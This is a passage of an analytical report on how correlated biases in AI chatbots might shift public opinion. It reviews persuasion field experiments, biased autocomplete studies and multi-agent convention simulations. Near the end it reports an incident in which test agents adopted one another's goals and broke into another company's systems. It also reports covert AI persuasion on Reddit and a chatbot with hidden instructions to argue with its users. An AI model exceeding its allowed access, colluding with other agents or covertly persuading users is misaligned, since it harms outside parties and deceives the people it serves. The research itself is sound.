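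| Jiang and colleagues | Similarity of different models' answers | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers |
| Spiro | Correlation of forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters |

Most of these baselines are too easy to beat. Some wrong answers on an exam are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessers. In the forecasting result, errors would be correlated even without a shared bias, because they all depend on the same unpredictable outcomes. For example, if two forecasters face events that are really 50:50, and each guesses 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

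Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, make a similar objection to the work on open-ended answers. Two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that shared a topic and format but differed in their ideas passed the 0.8 similarity mark that Jiang and colleagues used. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Jiang and colleagues did not collect people's answers for comparison, but Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett (2025), in which models' answers were much more alike than people's.

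The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they carry about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, by the variance formula from the first section. Using models from different companies may not reduce this correlation much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

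Shared errors also don't automatically spread to people. Spiro tested whether the models had influenced crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, after ChatGPT's release and detected no influence. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters.

### What makes biases alike, and what separates them

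Developers train on much of the same internet text, and some build on the same base model. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger of their two leaderboards, sharing an architecture raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data pipelines or train on text that other companies' models wrote. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

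No study has separated these causes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models' errors in estimating quantities, and could not distinguish models from the same family from the rest. Similar training text could produce this pattern, but so could features of the questions. The cause matters because a bias that comes from shared training text would probably survive many new releases, while one that spreads by copying could change soon after the leading company changes its model.

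Personalisation weakens AI systems' tendency to push all users in the same direction. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user revealed a political identity before asking a question. On abortion, GPT's answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, where 10 means legal in all cases. With no identity revealed, the average was 6.8. GPT adapted to the user, but its answers still leaned towards legal abortion overall. The other five systems declined to take a position in 76% to 100% of their answers, which reduces their influence when users ask direct questions, but not necessarily when the systems edit or draft text.

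Users' instructions have a stronger effect. In the Swedish study, models asked for a positive text wrote one 83% to 93% of the time, and models asked for a negative text complied at least 97% of the time. A model's default lean matters mainly when the user doesn't specify a stance.

Companies also replace their models every few months, and biases can change between releases. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how evenly models treat matched requests from opposing political sides. GPT-5 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 scored 43%, and GPT-5.5 scored 57%. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted to both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Over several years, biases specific to one release will partly cancel, leaving any lean that every release inherits.

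### The push the average person receives

A few companies supply most of the answers. Timoneda cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google, which count users differently. If we divide usage among ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in proportion to their users in the Pew survey from the first section, the shares are 52%, 28% and 20%.

With so few systems, biases cancel poorly even when they are independent. The variance formula still applies if the sum of the squared shares, here 0.39, replaces 1/n. If a typical system leans by 5 points, the average answer typically leans by 3.1 points with independent biases, 4.3 with a correlation of 0.6, and 4.7 with a correlation of 0.8. These two correlations are close to those in the Swedish study. So for these shares, moving from independent to strongly correlated biases increases the typical lean of the average answer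 by only about half.

A forecaster who can measure the leans directly doesn't need the formula. They can multiply each system's average lean on the issue, keeping the sign, by the share of adults who get its answers on that issue, and then add up the results. People who never ask count as zero. The table shows this calculation for the minimum wage, using invented figures.

| System | Adults who ask it about the minimum wage | Average lean (points) | Contribution to the push |
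|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | +3 | +0.24 |
| B | 5% | +6 | +0.30 |
| C | 2% | −4 | −0.08 |
| All | 15% | | +0.46 |

The same calculation gives a push of 2 points in the opening example, more than four times as large. With the smaller push and the same rate of persuasion, the direct effect is about 0.09 points instead of 0.4, or 230,000 people instead of a million.

Forecasters should measure each system's lean in the product as people use it, with the company's instructions in place and a realistic mix of requests. If users specify the stance in a third of their requests, and the system complies, a default lean of 4.5 points falls to an average of 3 across all requests. A forecast over several years should also average the lean over likely future releases, so the part of the lean that all releases share is the safest to count.

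Personalisation can hide a large difference behind the average. If half of system A's users are Democrats who get answers leaning 8 points in favour, and half are Republicans who get answers leaning 2 points against, the entry in the table is still +3, even though the answers push the two groups in opposite directions. If the groups' thresholds also differ, one group could jump while the other does not move. Forecasters should calculate the push separately for each group before averaging.

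## What have experiments on people found?

The minimum-wage example so far assumes that a chatbot's lean persuades one user in a hundred. Most experiments on AI persuasion are a poor guide to that figure because participants are paid to discuss a set topic with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. Two field experiments published in 2026 are closer to ordinary use. In one, a chatbot inserted arguments into everyday conversations. In the other, people changed how the social network X chose the posts they saw.

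### A chatbot that argued with its users for eight weeks

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to a covert group, a control group or an open group for the next eight weeks.

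In the covert group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the government to every person. It did this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation and only where the subject fitted naturally. The control and open groups used the chatbot without these instructions, but the open group had one more conversation at the end, in which a chatbot openly argued against each member's view of UBI.

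The researchers chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few people have fixed views on it, and conversations about jobs, money or AI can easily lead to it. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had not encountered it. The researchers then put an economics news story and some suggested topics on every participant's home screen. By the end, UBI had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the covert group.

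The table shows how far people moved toward the side the chatbot argued, with 95% intervals in brackets where available.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude index (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Five-point scale (points) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| View on paying every adult $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

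The open conversation moved people about ten times as far, and low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument affected only those who heard it, its effect on them was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two, and a smaller effect on each person who heard the argument accounts for a factor of five.

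The covert argument was also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Fading probably contributed too, since the open group answered the survey immediately after the conversation, while someone in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. However, the researchers picked out that group afterwards, and its members may differ from the rest in other ways.

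### A good measure of size, a poor one of shape

On the $1,500 question, the central estimate of 1 point happens to match the assumption of one user in a hundred, but the true figure could be zero or nearly four in a hundred. A chatbot that leaned the same way with everyone might also have less effect than this one, which Velez and colleagues had argue against whatever each person believed. About 60% of the covert group already supported UBI, so a chatbot that favoured it with everyone would have had fewer people to convert.

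The researchers asked one of the UBI questions every week and found no clear growth in the effect. The weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with standard errors of about 0.02. But if the effect had grown steadily to 0.034 over eight weeks, it would have risen by only about 0.004 a week, far too little for these surveys to detect.

There was also no sign that hearing the argument more often shifted people's views further. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how often UBI would come up, then compared people with many and few predicted openings. The third with the most went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78. If the effect were proportional to the number of conversations, their views would have shifted by roughly 0.05 and 0.02 standard deviations. That difference is too small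 for the experiment to distinguish from zero, so the result fits a proportional effect about as well as one that levels off after the first conversation.

The experiment also cannot measure influence between people. The covert group was 1,422 people spread across three states, so almost anyone they talked to about UBI was outside the study. The 1-point shift is therefore a direct effect, and the multiplier of 2 suggested earlier would make the collective effect 2 points. The experiment could not have produced a jump in public opinion either, because hardly anyone around the participants had been exposed to the argument.

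Before the main experiment, the researchers ran a test on the same platform that is closer to the minimum-wage example, because people discussed the topic directly. They paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. It gave half of them a balanced account and the other half a more positive one. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations.

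That is nearly half the effect of the open argument about UBI, though the topics and questions were different. One in a hundred may therefore be reasonable as an average across all of a chatbot's users but too low for those who discuss the topic with it. Such discussions are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude, of US conversations in one week of September 2026. About 0.5% were about elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind.

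The covert group was also slightly more suspicious of the chatbot than the control group, rating it 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on being biased. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their actual use did not detectably fall. The open conversation raised the two ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations, or 11 to 12 times as much, so suspicion grew roughly in proportion to persuasion. If that holds more generally, distrust weakly dampens the effect of a mild bias, whereas the earlier discussion of competition suggested it might not dampen it at all.

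### Switching X's feed on and off

A social media feed can show people political posts whenever they open the app, while a chatbot user can go for weeks without asking about politics. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, and an algorithmic one, which added posts from other accounts and changed the order. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

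The algorithm's political lean was fairly mild. Conservative posts made up 34% of political posts in the algorithmic feed and 31% in the chronological one. The algorithm changed the mix of sources more, cutting the share of posts from news organisations by more than half and raising the share from political activists by about a quarter.

About a quarter of the participants used the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who kept their existing feed.

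| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (95% interval) | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

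Switching the algorithm off produced no statistically significant changes, even though that comparison included three times as many people. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. If switching off had undone this, the index would have fallen by 0.12, but it rose by an estimated 0.02, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. Neither switching on nor switching off changed party allegiance or hostility toward the other party.

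Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they do not follow, and they choose to follow some of those accounts. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still follow the new accounts and see everything those accounts post. To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on with those of people who had not. The first group's feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

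This could also explain a result from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Those users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes. The study only measured what happens when the algorithm is switched off, and switching it off on X had no effect either. The result therefore doesn't show that feed algorithms have little political influence, although many people took it as evidence of that.

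The explanation isn't certain. Nobody followed the same people as they switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who used the chronological feed at the start had chosen it, and they were somewhat older and more educated than the rest. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the survey did not cover, such as how much they want to control what they see. The estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are also imprecise, with intervals that start below 2 points, and Facebook may simply differ from X.

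If the account-following explanation is right, an effect can persist after its cause is gone without any sudden jump. Each user's list of followed accounts preserves part of the effect, and the total effect can still be proportional to the size of the push. Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence that a population has crossed a threshold. Removing a bias also may not remove its effects. A chatbot that recommended particular newsletters or commentators could have a similar lasting effect through users' subscriptions, whereas a bias in a single answer probably would not.

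### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, which neither field experiment did. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, a human or an AI system tried to change participants' views on a British policy issue in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

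| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average of about 14 points.

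The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The limits cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Without them, the AI made three times as many claims, but its effect was only about 14 points instead of about 10. This is some of the best available evidence on the shape of the direct effect, and it suggests that additional argument has diminishing returns within a single conversation. The limits also changed the pace, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference.

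Earlier experiments by the UK AI Security Institute with 76,977 people found that training a model to persuade could make it as much as 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions as much as 27%. An unintended bias would not usually be strengthened by such training or instructions.

Most of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, on charitable giving, the AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21p and professional canvassers raised them by 7p, but after four and a half months neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

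Fading limits how much a repeated push can accumulate. Suppose the effect of each exposure shrinks by the same proportion every month, falling from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months. About 83% of the effect then survives each month, and a lean that adds the same amount every month levels off at 1/(1 − 0.83), or slightly less than six, times that amount. For example, if a chatbot moves its users by 0.1 points a month, the total shift approaches 0.6 points and gets about 90% of the way there within a year. This total is still proportional to the strength of the lean. The effects of brief daily exposures could fade at a quite different rate from those of one long argument.

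### Why is this persuasion hard to find outside experiments?

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Even if AI can out-argue world champions, it might not swing elections, because most voters haven't agreed to read what it writes, as participants in an experiment have.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for signs that AI had persuaded voters in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of this. Yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of the error that successful late Republican advertising would produce. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept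 talking for an hour or more, which is at most about one in 300 of the people contacted. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The text-message result is direct evidence for Simon's argument about attention. The election result is much weaker evidence, because it involved AI-generated advertisements rather than conversations, and polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons. If AI had moved voters by 1 point, as in the $1,500 question, a four-point polling error would hide the effect.

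Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's. Linch is not much impressed by the donation experiment, since giving away part of a £1 bonus may be weak evidence about larger gifts. But Linch describes a striking exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o take part in a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change their minds. Its accounts were apparently more successful than 98% of the forum's human users.

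People on that forum had asked for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to compete for their attention. The same is partly true of a biased chatbot. A user who asks about the minimum wage wants to read the answer, whereas the text-message campaign failed because it could not get people's attention. But people seldom raise the topic, which is the problem Velez and colleagues encountered. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to how often people ask about the issue than to the failure of AI advertising.

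### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

People also encounter AI's biases when they write with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, an early demonstration published in 2023, people wrote a social media post with an assistant that favoured one side of a question. They were more likely than people without an assistant to support that side in the post, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. People who spent five minutes on the post were affected too, so accepting suggestions to save time does not fully explain the result.

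Some of the same researchers published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments, writing short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. The researchers deliberately biased an AI assistant's suggestions. People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the suggestions favored, including people who accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, team member Mor Naaman says that warning people before or after they wrote did not help.

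Half a point is about the same as the effect of the open argument about UBI, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The topics and questions differ, but it is remarkable that suggested phrases could have a similar effect to a sustained argument even though most users considered the phrases fair. As with the open argument, the researchers measured views soon after exposure, so much of this effect could fade.

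*Reactive Writers* (2026) points to one way the suggestions might influence people. Writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they chose from. Someone with mixed feelings about the death penalty might agree with arguments on both sides but see only the arguments against it. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, but this would explain why people can be influenced without feeling contradicted.

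Tsirtsis and colleagues' model of AI-edited posts assumes that innate opinions never change. If the assistant also changes the writer's mind, as in these experiments, the same bias acts on both writer and reader, so the simulations may underestimate the shift. However, the Science Advances study used a deliberately biased assistant, and an ordinary one that polishes a finished draft would presumably have less influence.

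People also defer to AI on non-political judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a biased AI. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. If that rate stayed the same, an AI that disagreed with people on 5% of cases would change 1.6% of their answers, and one that disagreed on 10% would change 3.3%. The direct effect would then be proportional to how often the AI disagreed, at least until users started losing trust in it.

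### Chatbots' favourite words in human speech

All these experiments measured the people who used the system. Vocabulary might reveal influence on other people too, since people easily pick up words from each other. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some of the words it uses unusually often, such as "delve", became much more common in academic writing. The simplest explanation is that academics were using ChatGPT to write, though that would be a weaker explanation for any similar change in speech.

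Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, found that after ChatGPT's release, words it favours abruptly became more common in academic talks on YouTube. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped write. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, reduced this problem by using 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. They found a moderate rise in words associated with AI, but no consistent change in their synonyms.

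Some of the words may have been spreading anyway, and Anderson, Galpin and Juzek leave open whether AI caused the change. Even if it did, podcast guests who work in science and technology probably use chatbots heavily, so they may have picked up the words directly from AI rather than from other people. To measure the gain, researchers would need to find people who rarely read AI-written text, which is getting harder, and show that they learned the words from other people.

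The later history of "delve" suggests that a bias can be damped once people notice it. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that the word became less common in the abstracts of academic papers soon after people identified it as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024. Writers may have started deleting it, or newer models may have used it less. This evidence comes from writing, so it does not show whether people also stopped saying the word. But "significant", another word that ChatGPT favours, kept becoming more common. It is such an ordinary word in academic papers that few readers would have suspected a chatbot, so writers had little reason to avoid it.

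## What happens when AI systems coordinate with one another?

The experiments on people could measure how a chatbot affected its users, but little of what those users passed on to others. Groups of AI agents, meaning AI systems that act with little supervision, are easier to study because researchers can let a few dozen agents influence one another for hours, wipe their memories and start again. These experiments have produced the clearest jumps in any of the evidence on shared biases, but mostly under conditions that make jumps likely.

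### A game about picking the same word

In the naming game, a computer draws two agents at random from a group, and each picks a word from a short list without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters and includes an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention a group, so any wider agreement comes from pairs of agents trying to match.

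Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with four language models, usually in groups of 24 copies of the same model. For three of the models, groups choosing among ten letters settled on a single letter within 15 rounds, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of the fourth and least advanced model took longer.

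Any letter would have served equally well, but some won far more often than others. A few models had favourite letters from the start. More surprisingly, a preference also emerged in a version with only two letters, Q and M, where the agents had no detectable preference at first. Copies of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, chose M 50.8% of the time when their memories were empty, which is consistent with chance over 10,000 tries. By their third encounter they chose it 56% of the time, and their groups went on to favour M.

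This bias came from how the agents reacted to their own histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, returned to M 85% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history returned to Q only 45% of the time. So the agents were neutral only in their first choice. Asking a fresh copy of the model for its preference would miss the bias, but giving that copy a range of invented histories would reveal it.

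Once a group had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always played the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2%, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%. In a similar experiment with people, the figure was about 25%. Letters that groups favoured were harder to dislodge, and Llama 3.1 groups placed on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. The earlier threshold calculations suggested that very similar individuals would be hard to move once they had settled, but copies of one model can evidently be very hard or very easy to move, depending on the model and on what they have settled on.

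Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about the naming game during training and may be reproducing its well-known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model following a memorised script would ignore the committed agents, and that the favoured word differs between models. The reply is fairly convincing about which word the agents settle on, but less convincing about whether they would agree as readily in a task that didn't resemble a famous experiment.

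### Larger groups, more certain outcomes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of socially loaded words such as "man" and "woman". Running thousands of language models at once is expensive, so they recorded how likely each model was to pick each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. In checks against the real models, the simulated groups behaved nearly the same.

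In groups of 24, interaction could amplify a bias, create one or reverse one. GPT-4o and Llama agents initially preferred "Mexican" to "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" more often than expected from that preference alone. The agents were initially neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". They initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups more often chose "gay". With Llama, this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more.

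The strength of these effects depended heavily on the model. Llama groups settled on the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o groups showed only mild collective effects. For "her" and "his", the four models started with nearly identical leanings, but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". A forecaster who averaged the models' initial leanings, as in the earlier minimum-wage calculation, could not have predicted this split.

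The effects that were mild in groups of 24 GPT-4o agents also grew with group size. "African" beat "White" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and 100% with a thousand. The other models and word pairs followed the same pattern. Above a critical group size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

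A simplified calculation shows why group size matters. Suppose each agent is slightly more likely to pick word A at first, and the group then adopts whichever word more agents picked. The table gives the chance that the group adopts A.

| Chance that one agent first picks A | Group of 100 | Group of 10,000 | Group of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 51% | 58% | 98% |
| 50.2% | 52% | 66% | over 99.9% |
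| 51% | 58% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of that number. In a large enough group, almost any lean toward A therefore makes A nearly certain to come out ahead.

The effect on A's chances can still be proportional to the lean. In a group of 10,000, doubling the lean from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points doubles A's advantage over even odds, from 8 points to 16. In a group of a million, the smaller lean already makes A nearly certain, so doubling it changes almost nothing. The average across many groups can look smooth even though each group ends up entirely on one word, as with a jump at an unknown threshold.

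For very large groups, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field analysis, which tracks the share of agents holding each possible memory and assumes that chance differences between individual encounters average out. Under that assumption, a group's starting point determines which of the two words it settles on. The starting points that lead to a given word form that word's basin of attraction. Every group starts with empty memories, so for any given pair of words, large groups always settle on the same one. For some pairs, the other word is unstable, and a group that starts out using it will abandon it after a slight disturbance. For other pairs, the other word is stable, but a large group starting with empty memories never reaches it.

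Deployed agents don't always start with empty memories. Instructions from a company, or notes left by earlier agents, could lead a group to a different outcome, and the group might stay there even after someone removed the instructions. So an outcome that is guaranteed in these simulations is guaranteed only for groups that start the same way.

### Taking away the reward

These groups were designed to meet every condition for a jump. Their members were copies of one model with the same habits, they earned points for matching, and nobody outside the group corrected them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such experiments show that language models sustain a norm when someone gives them a stake in it, but don't show which norms they would form from stakes of their own.

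Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the reward points. GPT-4o agents heard labels from one another and chose one, and groups of 24 still reached agreement. Tanaka's explanation is that each agent treats what it hears as evidence about what to say next, so an accidental early choice gets copied and can spread to everyone. When the choice was between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run in groups of eight, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800. So neither agreement nor the effect of group size requires a reward. However, the agents had almost nothing to go on except what others had said, which is seldom true when the question is about policy.

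Two experiments used opinions instead of arbitrary labels. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), 50 Llama 3.2 agents discussed four policy topics for ten rounds, with no reward for agreeing. They held opinions from −2 to +2, read everyone else's opinions and reasons, and could move by one point a round. Up to ten agents stayed fixed at +2. The table shows how far the others moved towards +2 on average.

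| Fixed agents | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration policy | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 8 | 1.46 | 1.72 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

This is the most direct evidence of how the response in AI groups changes as fixed agents are added. On AI safety regulation, the first pair of fixed agents raised the average opinion by about 0.2 points, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.5 and the last by almost nothing. The response is steeper than proportional in the middle and then levels off, partly because opinions cannot go above +2. The averages show no sudden jump, but averaging could have smoothed out jumps that occurred at different points in different runs. On the other three topics, the agents' opinions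 moved by about 0.7 points even without fixed agents, presumably because of the model's own lean.

Berjawi and colleagues compared these results with the Friedkin–Johnsen opinion model, which Tsirtsis and colleagues extended to AI-edited posts. In that model, ten agents with fixed opinions moved the simulated population by only 0.47 points, about a third or a quarter as far as the Llama agents. But the comparison assumed that people give their initial opinions half the weight. Under the model's formula, cutting that weight from a half to a tenth would increase the shift almost fourfold. Less stubborn agents could therefore explain the difference without any threshold.

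El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated about 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents, and gave each agent its own persona. The agents exchanged messages for eight rounds about either a maths problem or a political statement. They typically began with weak opinions and became more certain. On the maths problems, groups corrected a wrong majority more often than they abandoned a correct one. On the political statements, opinion often drifted to the right. A forecaster relying on the earlier editing experiments would not have expected this drift, because the models in those experiments favoured feminism and abortion rights.

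El and colleagues also fitted the discussions with a magnet-based model like Michard and Bouchaud's. They found that social influence was strong enough, relative to the randomness in the agents' answers, for a group to sustain agreement on either side. In this report's terms, the gain could reach 1 even among agents with varied personas, which is some of the better evidence that jumps do not require identical agents. However, the prompts separated messages from friendly and unfriendly contacts, which may have encouraged agents to follow the friendly ones.

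The evidence from outside these experiments is more limited. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network without human users. The longer two agents had been connected, the more similar their posts became, with similarity growing sixfold in a year. Influence between connected agents would explain this, but so would a drift by all the agents towards the same style.

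A more worrying case came in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* that OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks, but the agents divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. So real agents can influence one another strongly even when no one rewards them for matching. A forecaster can't tell from one incident how often this happens or whether it involved a threshold.

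### Mixing models and adding people

A group that combines several models can still favor one model's choice. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed large, medium and small models from the same family. They gave each model a meaningless label and filled each agent's memory with its model's label. There was again no reward. In all seven families they tested, the strongest model's label won most often. When only two models took part, the stronger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time.

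Larger models may sway smaller ones because they more consistently repeat whichever label dominates their memory, and the smaller models gradually adopt it. Three models of similar size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is close to chance. Mixing evenly matched models therefore makes the winner less predictable, but it doesn't stop a group from agreeing. When a strong model works alongside cheaper ones, its bias may have more influence than its share of the agents would suggest.

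The effects of coordination also depend on which agents interact. In most of these experiments any agent could meet any other, but a deployed agent may deal with only a few. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the simulated agents from the group-size study on networks, the sparsest of which gave each agent four contacts. In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won on every network. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest networks, which would give developers more time to notice and correct a shift. On the network where the number of contacts varied most, though, committed agents typically needed to make up only 3% of the population to overturn a convention if they held the best-connected positions, compared with 16% if they were placed at random.

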